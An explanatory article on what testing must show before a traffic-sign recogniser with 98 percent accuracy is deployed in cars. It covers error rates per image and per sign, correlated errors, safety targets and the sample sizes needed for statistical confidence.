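# When a 98 percent accurate traffic-sign recogniser may be deployed: what testing must show

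## What a traffic-sign recogniser does and what "98 percent accurate" means

A traffic-sign recogniser is software that finds road signs in the images from a car's camera and determines what they require of the car. Carmakers use it to show the speed limit on the dashboard and to set the speed of cruise control. Driverless cars need it to obey the rules of the road. It usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures instead of following rules written by an engineer. Developers often report the network's accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Scores of about 98 percent are common.

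An accuracy of 98 percent is high for many purposes. It is harder to say whether a carmaker can rely on it, because the percentage doesn't show what the testers counted, where the pictures came from or what the car does with a wrong answer.

### From camera image to speed limit

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, on a motorway, and a round sign reading 60 stands ahead beside an exit lane. The driver intends to stay on the motorway.

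The software must first find the sign, a step called detection. A sign 200 metres away fills only about 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Detection can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not report a sign that is present. A false detection, or false positive, occurs when it reports a sign that is not there, for instance because a roadside advertisement resembles one.

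In more than 2,500 hours of driving, the Qualcomm system missed 0.49 percent of signs. It missed 0.32 percent on urban roads and 1.16 percent on highways, where, the researchers suggest, higher speed leaves fewer images of each sign. Any camera will miss signs that are hidden from view. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, rate a sign hidden behind a tree as a likely event with major impact.

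Once the software has cut the sign out of the image, a classifier assigns it to one type on a fixed list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system with 41 sign types, built for a small on-board computer. The typical error at this stage is a wrong class, such as labelling a 60 speed-limit sign as an 80. Signs missing from the list are a particular problem because the classifier tends to give them another sign's label with high confidence.

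The system rarely has to decide from a single image, because the camera takes many as the car approaches a sign. Tracking software links the successive images of one sign so that their labels can be pooled. Mishra and colleagues keep the last five labels for each sign and fix the reading once at least three agree and their average confidence is high enough. After that, only sustained and more confident evidence can change it. On night-time video of dense city traffic, this raised the share of signs correctly located and labelled from 64.75 to 75.33 percent. Pooling can also preserve mistakes. When the researchers dropped the vote and fixed the label on confidence alone, accuracy fell to 62.64 percent because the system kept early misreadings.

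Many cars then compare the reading with a map. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American motor insurers' research institute, describes some systems that look up the stored speed limit for the car's satellite position and others that take the limit from a camera. A map helps where no sign is in view, but it can be out of date, for instance at new roadworks, and then it conflicts with a correct reading.

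The last step is to determine whether the sign applies to the car. Lazar and colleagues tested a simple rule that counts a sign as relevant if it stands within five metres of a lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The rule was right for 76 percent of signs, but 36 percent of the signs it marked as relevant were not. The software may find, classify and track a sign like the 60 beside the exit lane correctly and still give the car the wrong limit. For the driver this is also a false detection, because the car reports a limit that does not apply to it. Discarding a sign that does apply is a miss.

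The correct speed limit depends on more than the lane. Euro NCAP, the European consumer organisation, scores new cars under its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), which defines the correct limit as the highest legal speed for the vehicle at that place and time and in those circumstances. A small plate under the sign may restrict the limit to lorries, to wet weather, to certain hours or to the next few hundred metres. Some signs, such as those at the entry to a town, change the limit without showing a number.

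A rough calculation shows how little the classifier affects the overall result. Suppose a car misses 0.49 percent of signs, as in the Qualcomm test, classifies 98 percent correctly, and judges relevance correctly for 76 percent. If the errors are independent, the car gets everything right for 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.76, or about 74 percent of signs. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy would raise that to about 75 percent. The calculation combines figures from different tests, and a car with a good lane map should do better than the five-metre rule, so 74 percent is not an estimate for any real car. But most of the errors in this example come from judging relevance, so a developer has more to gain from improving that step than from improving the classifier.

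### Ninety-eight percent of what?

Suppose a recogniser has a per-image accuracy of 98 percent, meaning that it classifies 98 percent of single camera images correctly. Tests of this kind normally use pictures already cropped around a sign, so the score cannot include missed signs, false detections or misapplied speed limits.

The per-sign error rate matters more to drivers than per-image accuracy. It is the share of physical signs on the road for which the system's final reading is wrong or missing. It can't be calculated from per-image accuracy alone, because it also depends on how far errors on the same sign tend to occur together, which engineers call correlated errors. Suppose that a recogniser with 98 percent per-image accuracy takes five images of each sign and goes by the majority. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least three wrong images in five would be about 0.00008,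 or one sign in 13,000. If instead all the errors came from signs that are misread in every image, perhaps because they are dirty, taking the majority would not help, and the rate would stay at one sign in 50. Real signs fall somewhere between these two cases.

A 2 percent error rate per sign produces many errors once many cars are on the road. A car that passes 20 signs a day would make 0.4 errors a day, or one every two and a half days. One driver would hardly notice that, but a manufacturer with a million such cars on the road would have 400,000 errors a day. These inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and many of the errors would do no harm.

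Accuracy on speed limits can also be measured by distance or by events, and Euro NCAP uses both. The distance measure is the share of kilometres driven with the correct limit on display. The event measure is the share of events, mainly changes of the limit, that the car handles correctly. At normal speeds, a change counts as correct if the display changes no more than two seconds before or after the legal limit does. A change on the display also counts as an event, so a car loses marks for showing a new limit where none exists.

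The two measures can differ widely on the same drive. If a car meets 20 changes of speed limit over 100 kilometres and gets two of them wrong for one kilometre each, it is 98 percent accurate by distance but 90 percent accurate by limit changes. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports a similar gap in a British road test, where the best car scored 98.39 percent by distance and 90.3 percent by limit changes. Accuracy by distance is higher because most of the distance is driven under an unchanged limit, which is easy to get right.

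### Where the figure was earned

A recogniser's accuracy also depends on the data used to test it. Mishra and colleagues compared a set of still images with the continuous recordings from which they came. The cameras, routes and weather were the same, but the stills excluded frames with severe glare or blur. One recogniser classified 89.70 percent of signs correctly on the stills and 72.90 percent on the video. On a standard measure of detection, three recognisers each scored between 20 and 30 percentage points lower on the video. A car cannot exclude frames with glare or blur, so the video figures are more relevant to deployment.

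A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. A change of country alone can cause one. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries, where it scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.38 on Qualcomm's recordings from more than 60 countries, which were made with the same arrangement of sensors. Training on the wider data raised that score to 0.65. In the Indian study, accuracy fell to 37.05 percent on a video with unfamiliar signs. Part of that drop was unavoidable because some of the signs were not among the classifier's 41 types, but a driver abroad would still get the wrong answer.

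An accuracy claim therefore needs a statement of the operating conditions (engineers call these the "operational design domain"): the roads, countries, weather, light and speeds for which the system is approved. Test conditions can be narrow. In the IIHS draft, for example, testers drive on a straight, flat, closed track in daylight, with a clean windscreen and no rain, snow or fog. If the car heads into the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. These restrictions make the results repeatable and comparable between cars, as a rating requires, but the results do not show how a system performs on a wet road at night.

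Safety engineering distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements and the system built to them are adequate for real use. Suppose the recogniser is required to classify at least 98 percent of the test images correctly. Running the test verifies whether it does. But if the requirements don't say that the car must ignore speed limits for lorries, the system can pass and still slow a family car to a lorry's speed. More test images of the same kind would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the requirements.

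### Errors of unequal weight

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, however dangerous it is. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives two examples of common confusions. A network that reads a limit of 20 as 70 may send a car past a school at more than three times the legal speed, whereas one that reads a school-crossing sign as a cycle-crossing sign still gives the driver or the car reason to take care.

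The researchers classified every possible confusion as harmless, minor, or liable to cause a serious accident. They then tested a network on 6,315 images, half the test set of a widely used German benchmark. It was 98.13 percent accurate, making about 118 errors. Of these, 17 were serious, 27 were minor and about 74 were harmless. If the imagined fleet's errors had the same mix, nearly 58,000 of its 400,000 daily mistakes would be serious. Benchmark images do not reflect how often each sign occurs on real roads, so this figure too is only an illustration.

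To compare networks, Gao and colleagues gave each serious error 10 points, each minor error 1 point and each harmless error none. The risk score is the average number of points per image, and the safety score is 1 / (1 + risk). For the network above, the risk is (17 × 10 + 27) / 6,315, or 0.031, and the safety score is about 97 percent. A more accurate recogniser can have a lower safety score. The team combined three networks in several ways, and the most accurate combination, at 98.50 percent, made 13 serious and 42 minor errors. Another combination was 98.40 percent accurate but had a better safety score, because it made 11 serious and 24 minor errors. The difference of two serious errors could be chance, but the difference of 18 minor errors is harder to attribute to chance.

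The points are a matter of judgement. A serious error scores ten, but it could have been given a hundred. The table also counts it as harmless when the network mistakes a stop sign for a general danger sign. That may be defensible where an attentive driver can see the junction, but it is hard to accept for a car that depends on the reading to stop. How bad an error is depends on what happens next, which is determined by the car rather than the recogniser.

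### Three uses of one recogniser

In the least risky use, the car only displays a limit or a warning. Carlton and Eshete describe a Volvo system that shows the detected limit on the instrument panel and can add a flashing light or a sound when the driver exceeds it. If the display shows 70 in a 20 zone, the driver can look at the street and ignore it. The harm is mostly indirect. A driver who missed the real sign gets no correct reminder, and one who sees too many wrong warnings may start ignoring them.

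In the second use, cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the limit the recogniser reads. Carlton and Eshete describe Ford's system, which lowers the car's speed when it identifies a limit below the set speed. Under Euro NCAP's rules, such a system may adopt a new limit with or without the driver's confirmation, and should speed up as traffic allows when the limit rises. Misreading a 20 sign as 70 can therefore make the car accelerate, and the reverse error can slow it sharply on a fast road. The driver can still intervene, but must first notice the error. Carlton and Eshete list over-reliance as a separate risk, because people who grow used to a system that usually works may not notice when it fails.

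Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which the EU requires in new cars, determines the speed limit and then either warns the driver or slows the car. IIHS calls systems that warn the driver "advisory" and those that slow the car "active", and notes that drivers can typically override active systems.

A driverless car has no driver to correct a misread sign. In Waymo's taxis, the example Carlton and Eshete give, passengers may sit in the back seat and take no part in the driving. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps that it prepares before it serves an area, so the car can still act correctly after misreading a sign if the other sources correct the mistake. The same recogniser, wrong on 2 percent of images, could be a tolerable nuisance on a Volvo's dashboard but unacceptable as a driverless car's only source for a stop sign.

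## How low the error rate must be

A carmaker must decide how much harm is acceptable before it can say how low a recogniser's error rate must be. Engineers express that decision as a safety target, the highest tolerable frequency of a harmful event, and set it before testing so that the results cannot influence it. They then identify the failures that could cause the harm and work out what share of camera images the software may get wrong without exceeding the target.

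Specialists disagree about how to set the target error rate. Some compare the system with human driving, some use a fixed scale on which worse harm must be rarer, and some ask whether any of the remaining risk is unreasonable. The choice matters because a recogniser can satisfy one of these rules and fail another.

### Safer than driving without it

The most familiar rule is that people should be safer with the system than without it. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) expresses it as an inequality:

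k × (injury rate with the system) < (injury rate with human drivers)

The factor k is a safety margin. If k is 2, the system must cause less than half as many injuries as human drivers do. The inequality must hold separately at each of three levels of injury, so a reduction in slight injuries cannot make up for an increase in severe ones. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

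*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates the risk for each kind of traffic situation and adds up the results. Each estimate is the probability of a crash multiplied by the severity of the consequences and by how often the car meets the situation.

The best-known argument for acting on this rule early appears in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by RAND, an American policy research institute. It presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared early and late introduction of driverless cars in 500 scenarios. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars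 save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most, partly because the researchers expect cars to improve faster when more are on the road.

Kalra said the right time to put driverless cars on sale is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a crash involving even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that halts the industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the study.

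The main objection is that it is hard to tell whether a system meets the rule. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an unfair comparison that is easy to make, between a new car with the latest safety features on empty city streets in fair weather and the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car and also drives in snow, at twilight and on dangerous secondary roads. Road type alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five in Pennsylvania. Deaths are also rare, at about one per 74 million miles in the United States, so a new fleet needs years of driving before anyone can compare death rates. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, add that public crash reports omit the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether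 a car is safer than a human driver.

In this comparison, automation can also be credited with a safety gain that comes from another component. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10 percent below average, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. Switching on the automation makes these cars more dangerous, but they are still safer than the older cars around them. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off.

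A sign recogniser usually comes with other safety equipment in a new car, so its maker should compare the same cars and drivers with the recogniser on and off. A display that is wrong on 2 percent of signs could easily pass this test, because a driver who overlooks one sign in ten would benefit from it as long as they keep watching the road.

It is also unclear how large the safety margin should be. According to Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. In RAND's early scenario, deployment begins when automated cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers.

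### A fixed target for each severity

Aviation regulators avoid the comparison with humans by setting numerical limits on failures in advance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator (FAA) for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
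|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

With a fixed scale, engineers know the target before they design anything. They don't have to find out how well people perform the same task, and they can divide the target among the parts of a system. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, a limit of 10⁻³ failures per hour would allow 1,000 failures a day across the fleet, while a limit of 10⁻⁹ would allow one every 1,000 days.

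The target also needs a suitable unit. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The network is active only while the aircraft approaches to land, so its limit is set per approach, at 10⁻⁴. For a sign recogniser, the natural unit would be a sign or a kilometre.

The scale's weakness is that someone must first decide which class a failure belongs to, and that depends on what the rest of the aircraft does. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a network that reads airport signs gets the most lenient of several assurance levels as long as it only informs the pilots. The requirements become stricter as the automation relies more on the network, even though the network's task stays the same.

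A low calculated probability can also create false confidence. According to the FAA, meeting the numerical target is some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. Engineers must consider whether several parts could fail from one common cause, and as a rule no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable they calculate it to be. The agency does not require a numerical analysis for minor failures.

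### No unreasonable risk

Carmakers generally use a definition of safety that contains no number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace it to ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

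An advantage of this definition is that it allows us to reject a system because of whom it harms. Koopman and Widen imagine that automation halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. For example, 100 deaths, 20 of them pedestrians, might become 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would not accept this, even though fewer people die in total.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes an extreme thought experiment. Driverless cars reduce annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He uses it to argue that the number of lives saved alone does not determine whether a system is acceptable.

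Koopman does not think the usual definition prevents such outcomes by itself. He argues that, in practice, regulators look for a specific defect that a recall can fix, so even the most dangerous model on the market counts as safe enough if nobody can identify a pattern in its crashes. A fleet that drove like average 18-year-olds might have no identifiable defect yet make a city's roads more dangerous. He therefore treats the absence of unreasonable risk as one of several conditions, all of which a car must meet. The others include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and obedience to traffic rules unless there is a good reason to break them.

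One objection to this approach is that it is vague. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined a United Nations regulation and an EU regulation on automated driving. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving performance as the baseline for what is acceptable. According to the review, it is unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics.

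A more serious objection is that the extra conditions can lead to more deaths. In the example with 100 deaths, a regulator who rejects the system because of the pedestrians gives up a net saving of 50 lives. Koopman accepts that a system meeting all his conditions may save somewhat fewer lives at first. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question that cannot be settled with RAND's model, which counts only total deaths.

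A carmaker can combine the rules by requiring a positive risk balance for the whole car, setting fixed targets for the components, and checking separately that no group bears more risk than before. For the last check, the maker needs the recogniser's overall error rate and also separate rates for signs that protect particular people, such as speed limits outside schools, and for conditions such as darkness.

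### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers turn acceptable risk into requirements for a component by rating each hazard on three scales. Severity is how serious the resulting injuries could be. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause those injuries. Controllability is how easily the driver or other people can still prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how much protection the carmaker must build in against that hazard.

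If a recogniser reads a 20 sign outside a school as 70, severity is high because a car at that speed could kill a child. Exposure depends on how often the car passes schools while children are about. Controllability is high if the car only displays the reading and lower if cruise control acts on it. Koopman and Widen warn that this rating becomes problematic for cars without a driver.

A rough calculation shows how much the driver contributes. The imagined recogniser misreads 2 percent of signs, so a car that passes 20 signs a day misreads one about every two and a half days. If 17 in every 118 errors are serious, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, the car makes a serious error about every 17 days. If the driver notices and corrects 99 of every 100 serious errors, an uncorrected one occurs about every 1,700 days, or nearly five years. To achieve the same frequency without a driver or any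 other safeguard, the carmaker would have to reduce the error rate from 2 percent to 0.02 percent.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that drivers correct 99 in 100 serious errors. If drivers come to trust the display and correct only 90 in 100, uncorrected serious errors become ten times as frequent, even though the software has not changed.

### From a safety target to a per-image requirement

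Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement for a neural network step by step. The example comes from aviation, but the task resembles that of a car's recogniser. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs and alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area, such as a one-way taxiway. Pai corrects and extends Dmitriev and colleagues' 2024 analysis of an earlier version of the system.

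Aircraft makers have so far applied numerical failure targets only to hardware. For software, they follow a development process that is stricter when the consequences of failure are worse. Pai argues that a trained network can have a failure probability too, even though it always gives the same answer to the same image. Nobody can predict which images will arrive, so the share the network gets wrong over a long period serves as its failure rate.

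The derivation begins with the consequences of a failure. Pilots already watch for these signs and slow down before restricted areas, so the alert is extra protection in case they are distracted. Pai therefore uses the rating "minor" for a failure of the alert, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Engineers then divide this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause the failure. The sign detector receives a tenth of the system's allowance, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for an average flight of four hours. An aircraft passes an average of two "No Entry" signs per flight, so Pai halves the figure. The detector's permitted probability of failing to report a sign is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

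The detector examines 12 images of each sign, a number that follows from how quickly the aircraft must stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres a second), the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 metres per second every second. The system must recognise a sign from no more than 85 metres away. On these figures, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. Twelve images in that time would be about ten a second.

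The software reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. If the images are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability that the system misses the sign:

P(miss) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

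Here k is the number of images in which the network fails, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12, which is 792 for k = 7. The probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds p down to 0.1 for safety, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

By this calculation, the network needs to detect the sign in only 90 percent of images for the system to miss no more than one sign in 5,000.

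The result depends on the threshold. The network may miss a sign in up to about 17 percent of images if five detections are enough to report it, but in only about 9 percent if the system needs seven. A low threshold makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. Pai does not yet include false detections in the calculation, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

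The permitted miss rate also depends on the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead and arrived at a threshold of five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image. Pai considers the justification weak. With the same threshold and miss rate, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance.

The requirement is so lenient partly because the pilot remains the main protection. If an aircraft depended on the detector alone and a miss could kill someone, the failure would belong in a stricter class. The limit for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, 10,000 times lower than for a minor one. Even then, the binomial formula would require the network to detect the sign in only about 97 percent of images. Seven percentage points of accuracy seem too few to make a system 10,000 times as reliable. The formula gives that result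 because it assumes that the images are independent.

### When the images fail together

The recogniser with 98 percent per-image accuracy would easily meet Pai's requirement. Suppose it takes 12 images of each sign and every misclassified image counts as a miss. If errors are independent across images, the probability of seven or more misses is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one sign in a billion.

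If the errors are fully correlated, the recogniser gets either all 12 images of a sign right or all 12 wrong. It then misses 2 percent of signs, which is 100 times the allowance. The per-image accuracy is 98 percent in both cases, but the probability of missing a sign differs by a factor of more than 20 million. A network that only just meets the 90 percent requirement would miss one sign in ten if its errors were fully correlated, which is 500 times the allowance.

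Even a small correlation between errors on images of the same sign is enough to use up the whole allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose that 1 percent of the 98 percent recogniser's errors come from signs that it misses in every image, while the rest are independent. Such signs make up 1 percent of 2 percent of all signs, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the probability of missing a sign in each case.

| Per-image accuracy | All errors independent | 1 percent of errors on signs missed in every image | All errors on signs missed in every image |
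|---|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| 90 percent | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻¹ |

Errors are likely to be correlated because images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. Dirt covering part of the sign or low sun shining into the lens will usually affect most of the 12 images.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how much combining successive images reduces errors in recognising traffic signs. They used series of pictures taken as a car approached German signs, and digitally added rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other defects. Their network misclassified 7.89 percent of single images. When they used the most frequent answer from ten successive images of each sign, 3.69 percent of the results were still wrong.

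If errors were independent, an error rate of 7.89 percent per image would mean about a 0.05 percent chance that at least five of ten images are wrong. Groß and colleagues observed a rate more than 60 times as high. They also tested a method that multiplies the uncertainties of successive images as if they were independent, and found it highly overconfident.

The experiment probably overstates the correlation for some defects, because the researchers let only motion blur and artificial backlight change within a series. Real rain and haze vary a little between images, although dirt on a sign does not. The experiment also concerned wrong labels, whereas Pai's example concerns missed signs. Still, if pooling reduced the imagined recogniser's errors in the same proportion, the recogniser would get about 0.9 percent of signs wrong, nearly 50 times Pai's allowance.

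### Setting the requirement and checking it

Pai is aware that the images are not independent, since they come from one camera in a fixed order and the network responds to similar images in similar ways. Pai defends the assumption of independence on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements. To verify that the system meets them, engineers must use realistic sequences of correlated images and may not use the binomial formula.

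This defence works for the requirement on the complete detector, which must miss a sign in fewer than one in 5,000 taxi operations. If engineers test that requirement directly on realistic sequences, the result will reflect any correlation. A detector that misses every image of some signs will fail the test, whatever its designers assumed earlier.

It does not work for the 90 percent requirement on its own. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" and represent the worst behaviour that is still tolerable. But the derivation gets from 90 percent per image to one miss in 5,000 only by assuming that errors on different images are independent. Pai also describes a worse case, in which the network fails consistently on a whole sequence. A network could miss one sign in ten throughout its sequence and still detect signs in 90 percent of images. Testing it on correlated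 images would not reveal this problem if the testers counted only the share of images it got right.

This matters when a carmaker buys the network from a supplier. Per-image accuracy is easy to measure and write into a contract, whereas testing the complete detector requires a very large number of different signs. If the contract specifies only per-image accuracy, the supplier can fulfil it with a network that misses signs at 500 times the allowed rate. The carmaker should treat 90 percent as a minimum for starting work on the network, and base acceptance on the per-sign error rate.

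Failures can also be correlated across a fleet, because every car runs the same software, and the per-sign rate can hide this. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the manufacturer withdraws it, and that such common causes can invalidate forecasts based on the assumption that failures are random and independent.

An average error rate does not show whether the errors are concentrated on particular signs. A recogniser that misreads every sign on 2 percent of passes has the same average error rate as one that always misreads the same 2 percent of signs. With the first, an average of 49 in every 50 cars passing a school will read its speed limit correctly, whereas with the second, every car in the fleet may misread it, putting the children at that school at greater risk. Koopman's condition that no identifiable group should bear substantially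 more risk would rule this out. To check that condition, a carmaker has to record which signs its cars repeatedly misread, as well as how many they misread in total.

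## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

A carmaker that has set a target for the per-sign error rate has to show that its recogniser meets it. Testers can only check a sample of signs, and the software may do well on that sample by luck. Statistical formulas give the sample size needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. The examples below use a target of one error in 5,000 signs (2 × 10⁻⁴), counting any wrong or missing reading as an error. Pai took this figure for an aircraft's sign detector from the earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues.

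### A test without errors

If a recogniser misreads each sign with probability p, independently of the others, it reads n signs in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, this is 82 percent for 1,000 signs, 37 percent for 5,000 and 5 percent for about 15,000. An error-free test on 1,000 signs is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because one that only just fails the target would pass the test about 82 percent of the time. Engineers say that an error-free test on about 15,000 signs shows an error rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ "with 95 percent confidence", because a recogniser with a higher error rate would pass at most about 5 percent of the time.

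For any confidence level C, the number of signs follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p at 95 percent confidence. Equivalently, the "rule of three" says that after n trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

A confidence of 95 percent means that a recogniser worse than the target would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, not that the recogniser has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target. The level is a convention. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for vehicle components. At that level about 3,500 signs would be enough, but a recogniser with exactly the target error rate would pass half the time. At 99 percent the test would need about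 23,000 signs.

A bad recogniser makes errors early in testing. One that gets 2 percent of signs wrong has only a 5 percent chance of reading 150 signs without an error, and would make about 300 errors in 15,000.

A recogniser that is better than required often fails this test too. If its true error rate is half the target, it has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 15,000 signs. Even a recogniser ten times better than required would fail about one time in four. To pass the shortest possible test, a carmaker needs either luck or software far better than the target.

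### What an error costs

Testers can allow some errors if they check more signs. The calculation then uses the probability of k errors or fewer, and sets that to 5 percent:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

The table gives the result for a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

| Errors found | Signs required for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
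| 5 | 52,600 |
| 10 | 84,800 |

The first error adds about 8,700 signs to the test. But good software is less likely to fail the longer tests. A recogniser with half the permitted error rate would have about a three in four chance of making no more than 10 errors in 84,800 signs.

Testers have to choose a row of this table before they start. Suppose they plan for 15,000 signs, find one error and then extend the test to 23,700. A recogniser whose error rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, and each further extension raises it again.

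### Hoeffding's inequality

Pai uses a different formula for the neural network inside the aircraft's detector. The network may miss a sign in at most 10 percent of test images, and the detector exceeds its allowance if the network's true miss rate is above about 12.4 percent. The test result should therefore be close to the true rate, and Pai sets the tolerance at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the two limits.

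Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a measured rate is off by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the highest acceptable value of that probability, the required number of samples is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 independent samples. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number.

The figure is pessimistic, as Pai acknowledges, because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. Measured rates vary most from sample to sample when the true rate is near 50 percent, and the inequality covers that case even though this network should miss only about 10 percent of images. Pai suggests the normal approximation as an alternative, which would give about 6,800 samples at a miss rate of 10 percent.

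Hoeffding's inequality is hardly usable for rare errors. With a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 95 percent confidence, it requires testing about 46 million signs, whereas the zero-error calculation requires 15,000.

The inequality makes no assumption about the distribution but assumes independent samples, so a carmaker cannot meet Pai's figure by taking 26,393 successive images of a few hundred signs.

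### Many pictures of few signs

The best-known public test set for sign recognition has this problem. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes a German benchmark with 12,630 test images. They kept exactly 30 images of each physical sign, so the test set shows only 421 signs.

The usual 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n independent images is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For a score of 98 percent on 12,630 images, it is about 0.24 percentage points. If there were 30 images of each sign and the classifier got either all 30 right or all 30 wrong, the test would contain only 421 independent results, and the margin would be about 1.3 points. The true accuracy could then plausibly be anywhere from 96.7 to 99.3 percent.

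Real errors lie between these extremes. To account for the correlation ρ between results on images of the same sign, statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per sign. With 30 images per sign, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 12,630 images equivalent to only about 3,200 independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 reduces that to about 815 and widens the margin of error to nearly one percentage point.

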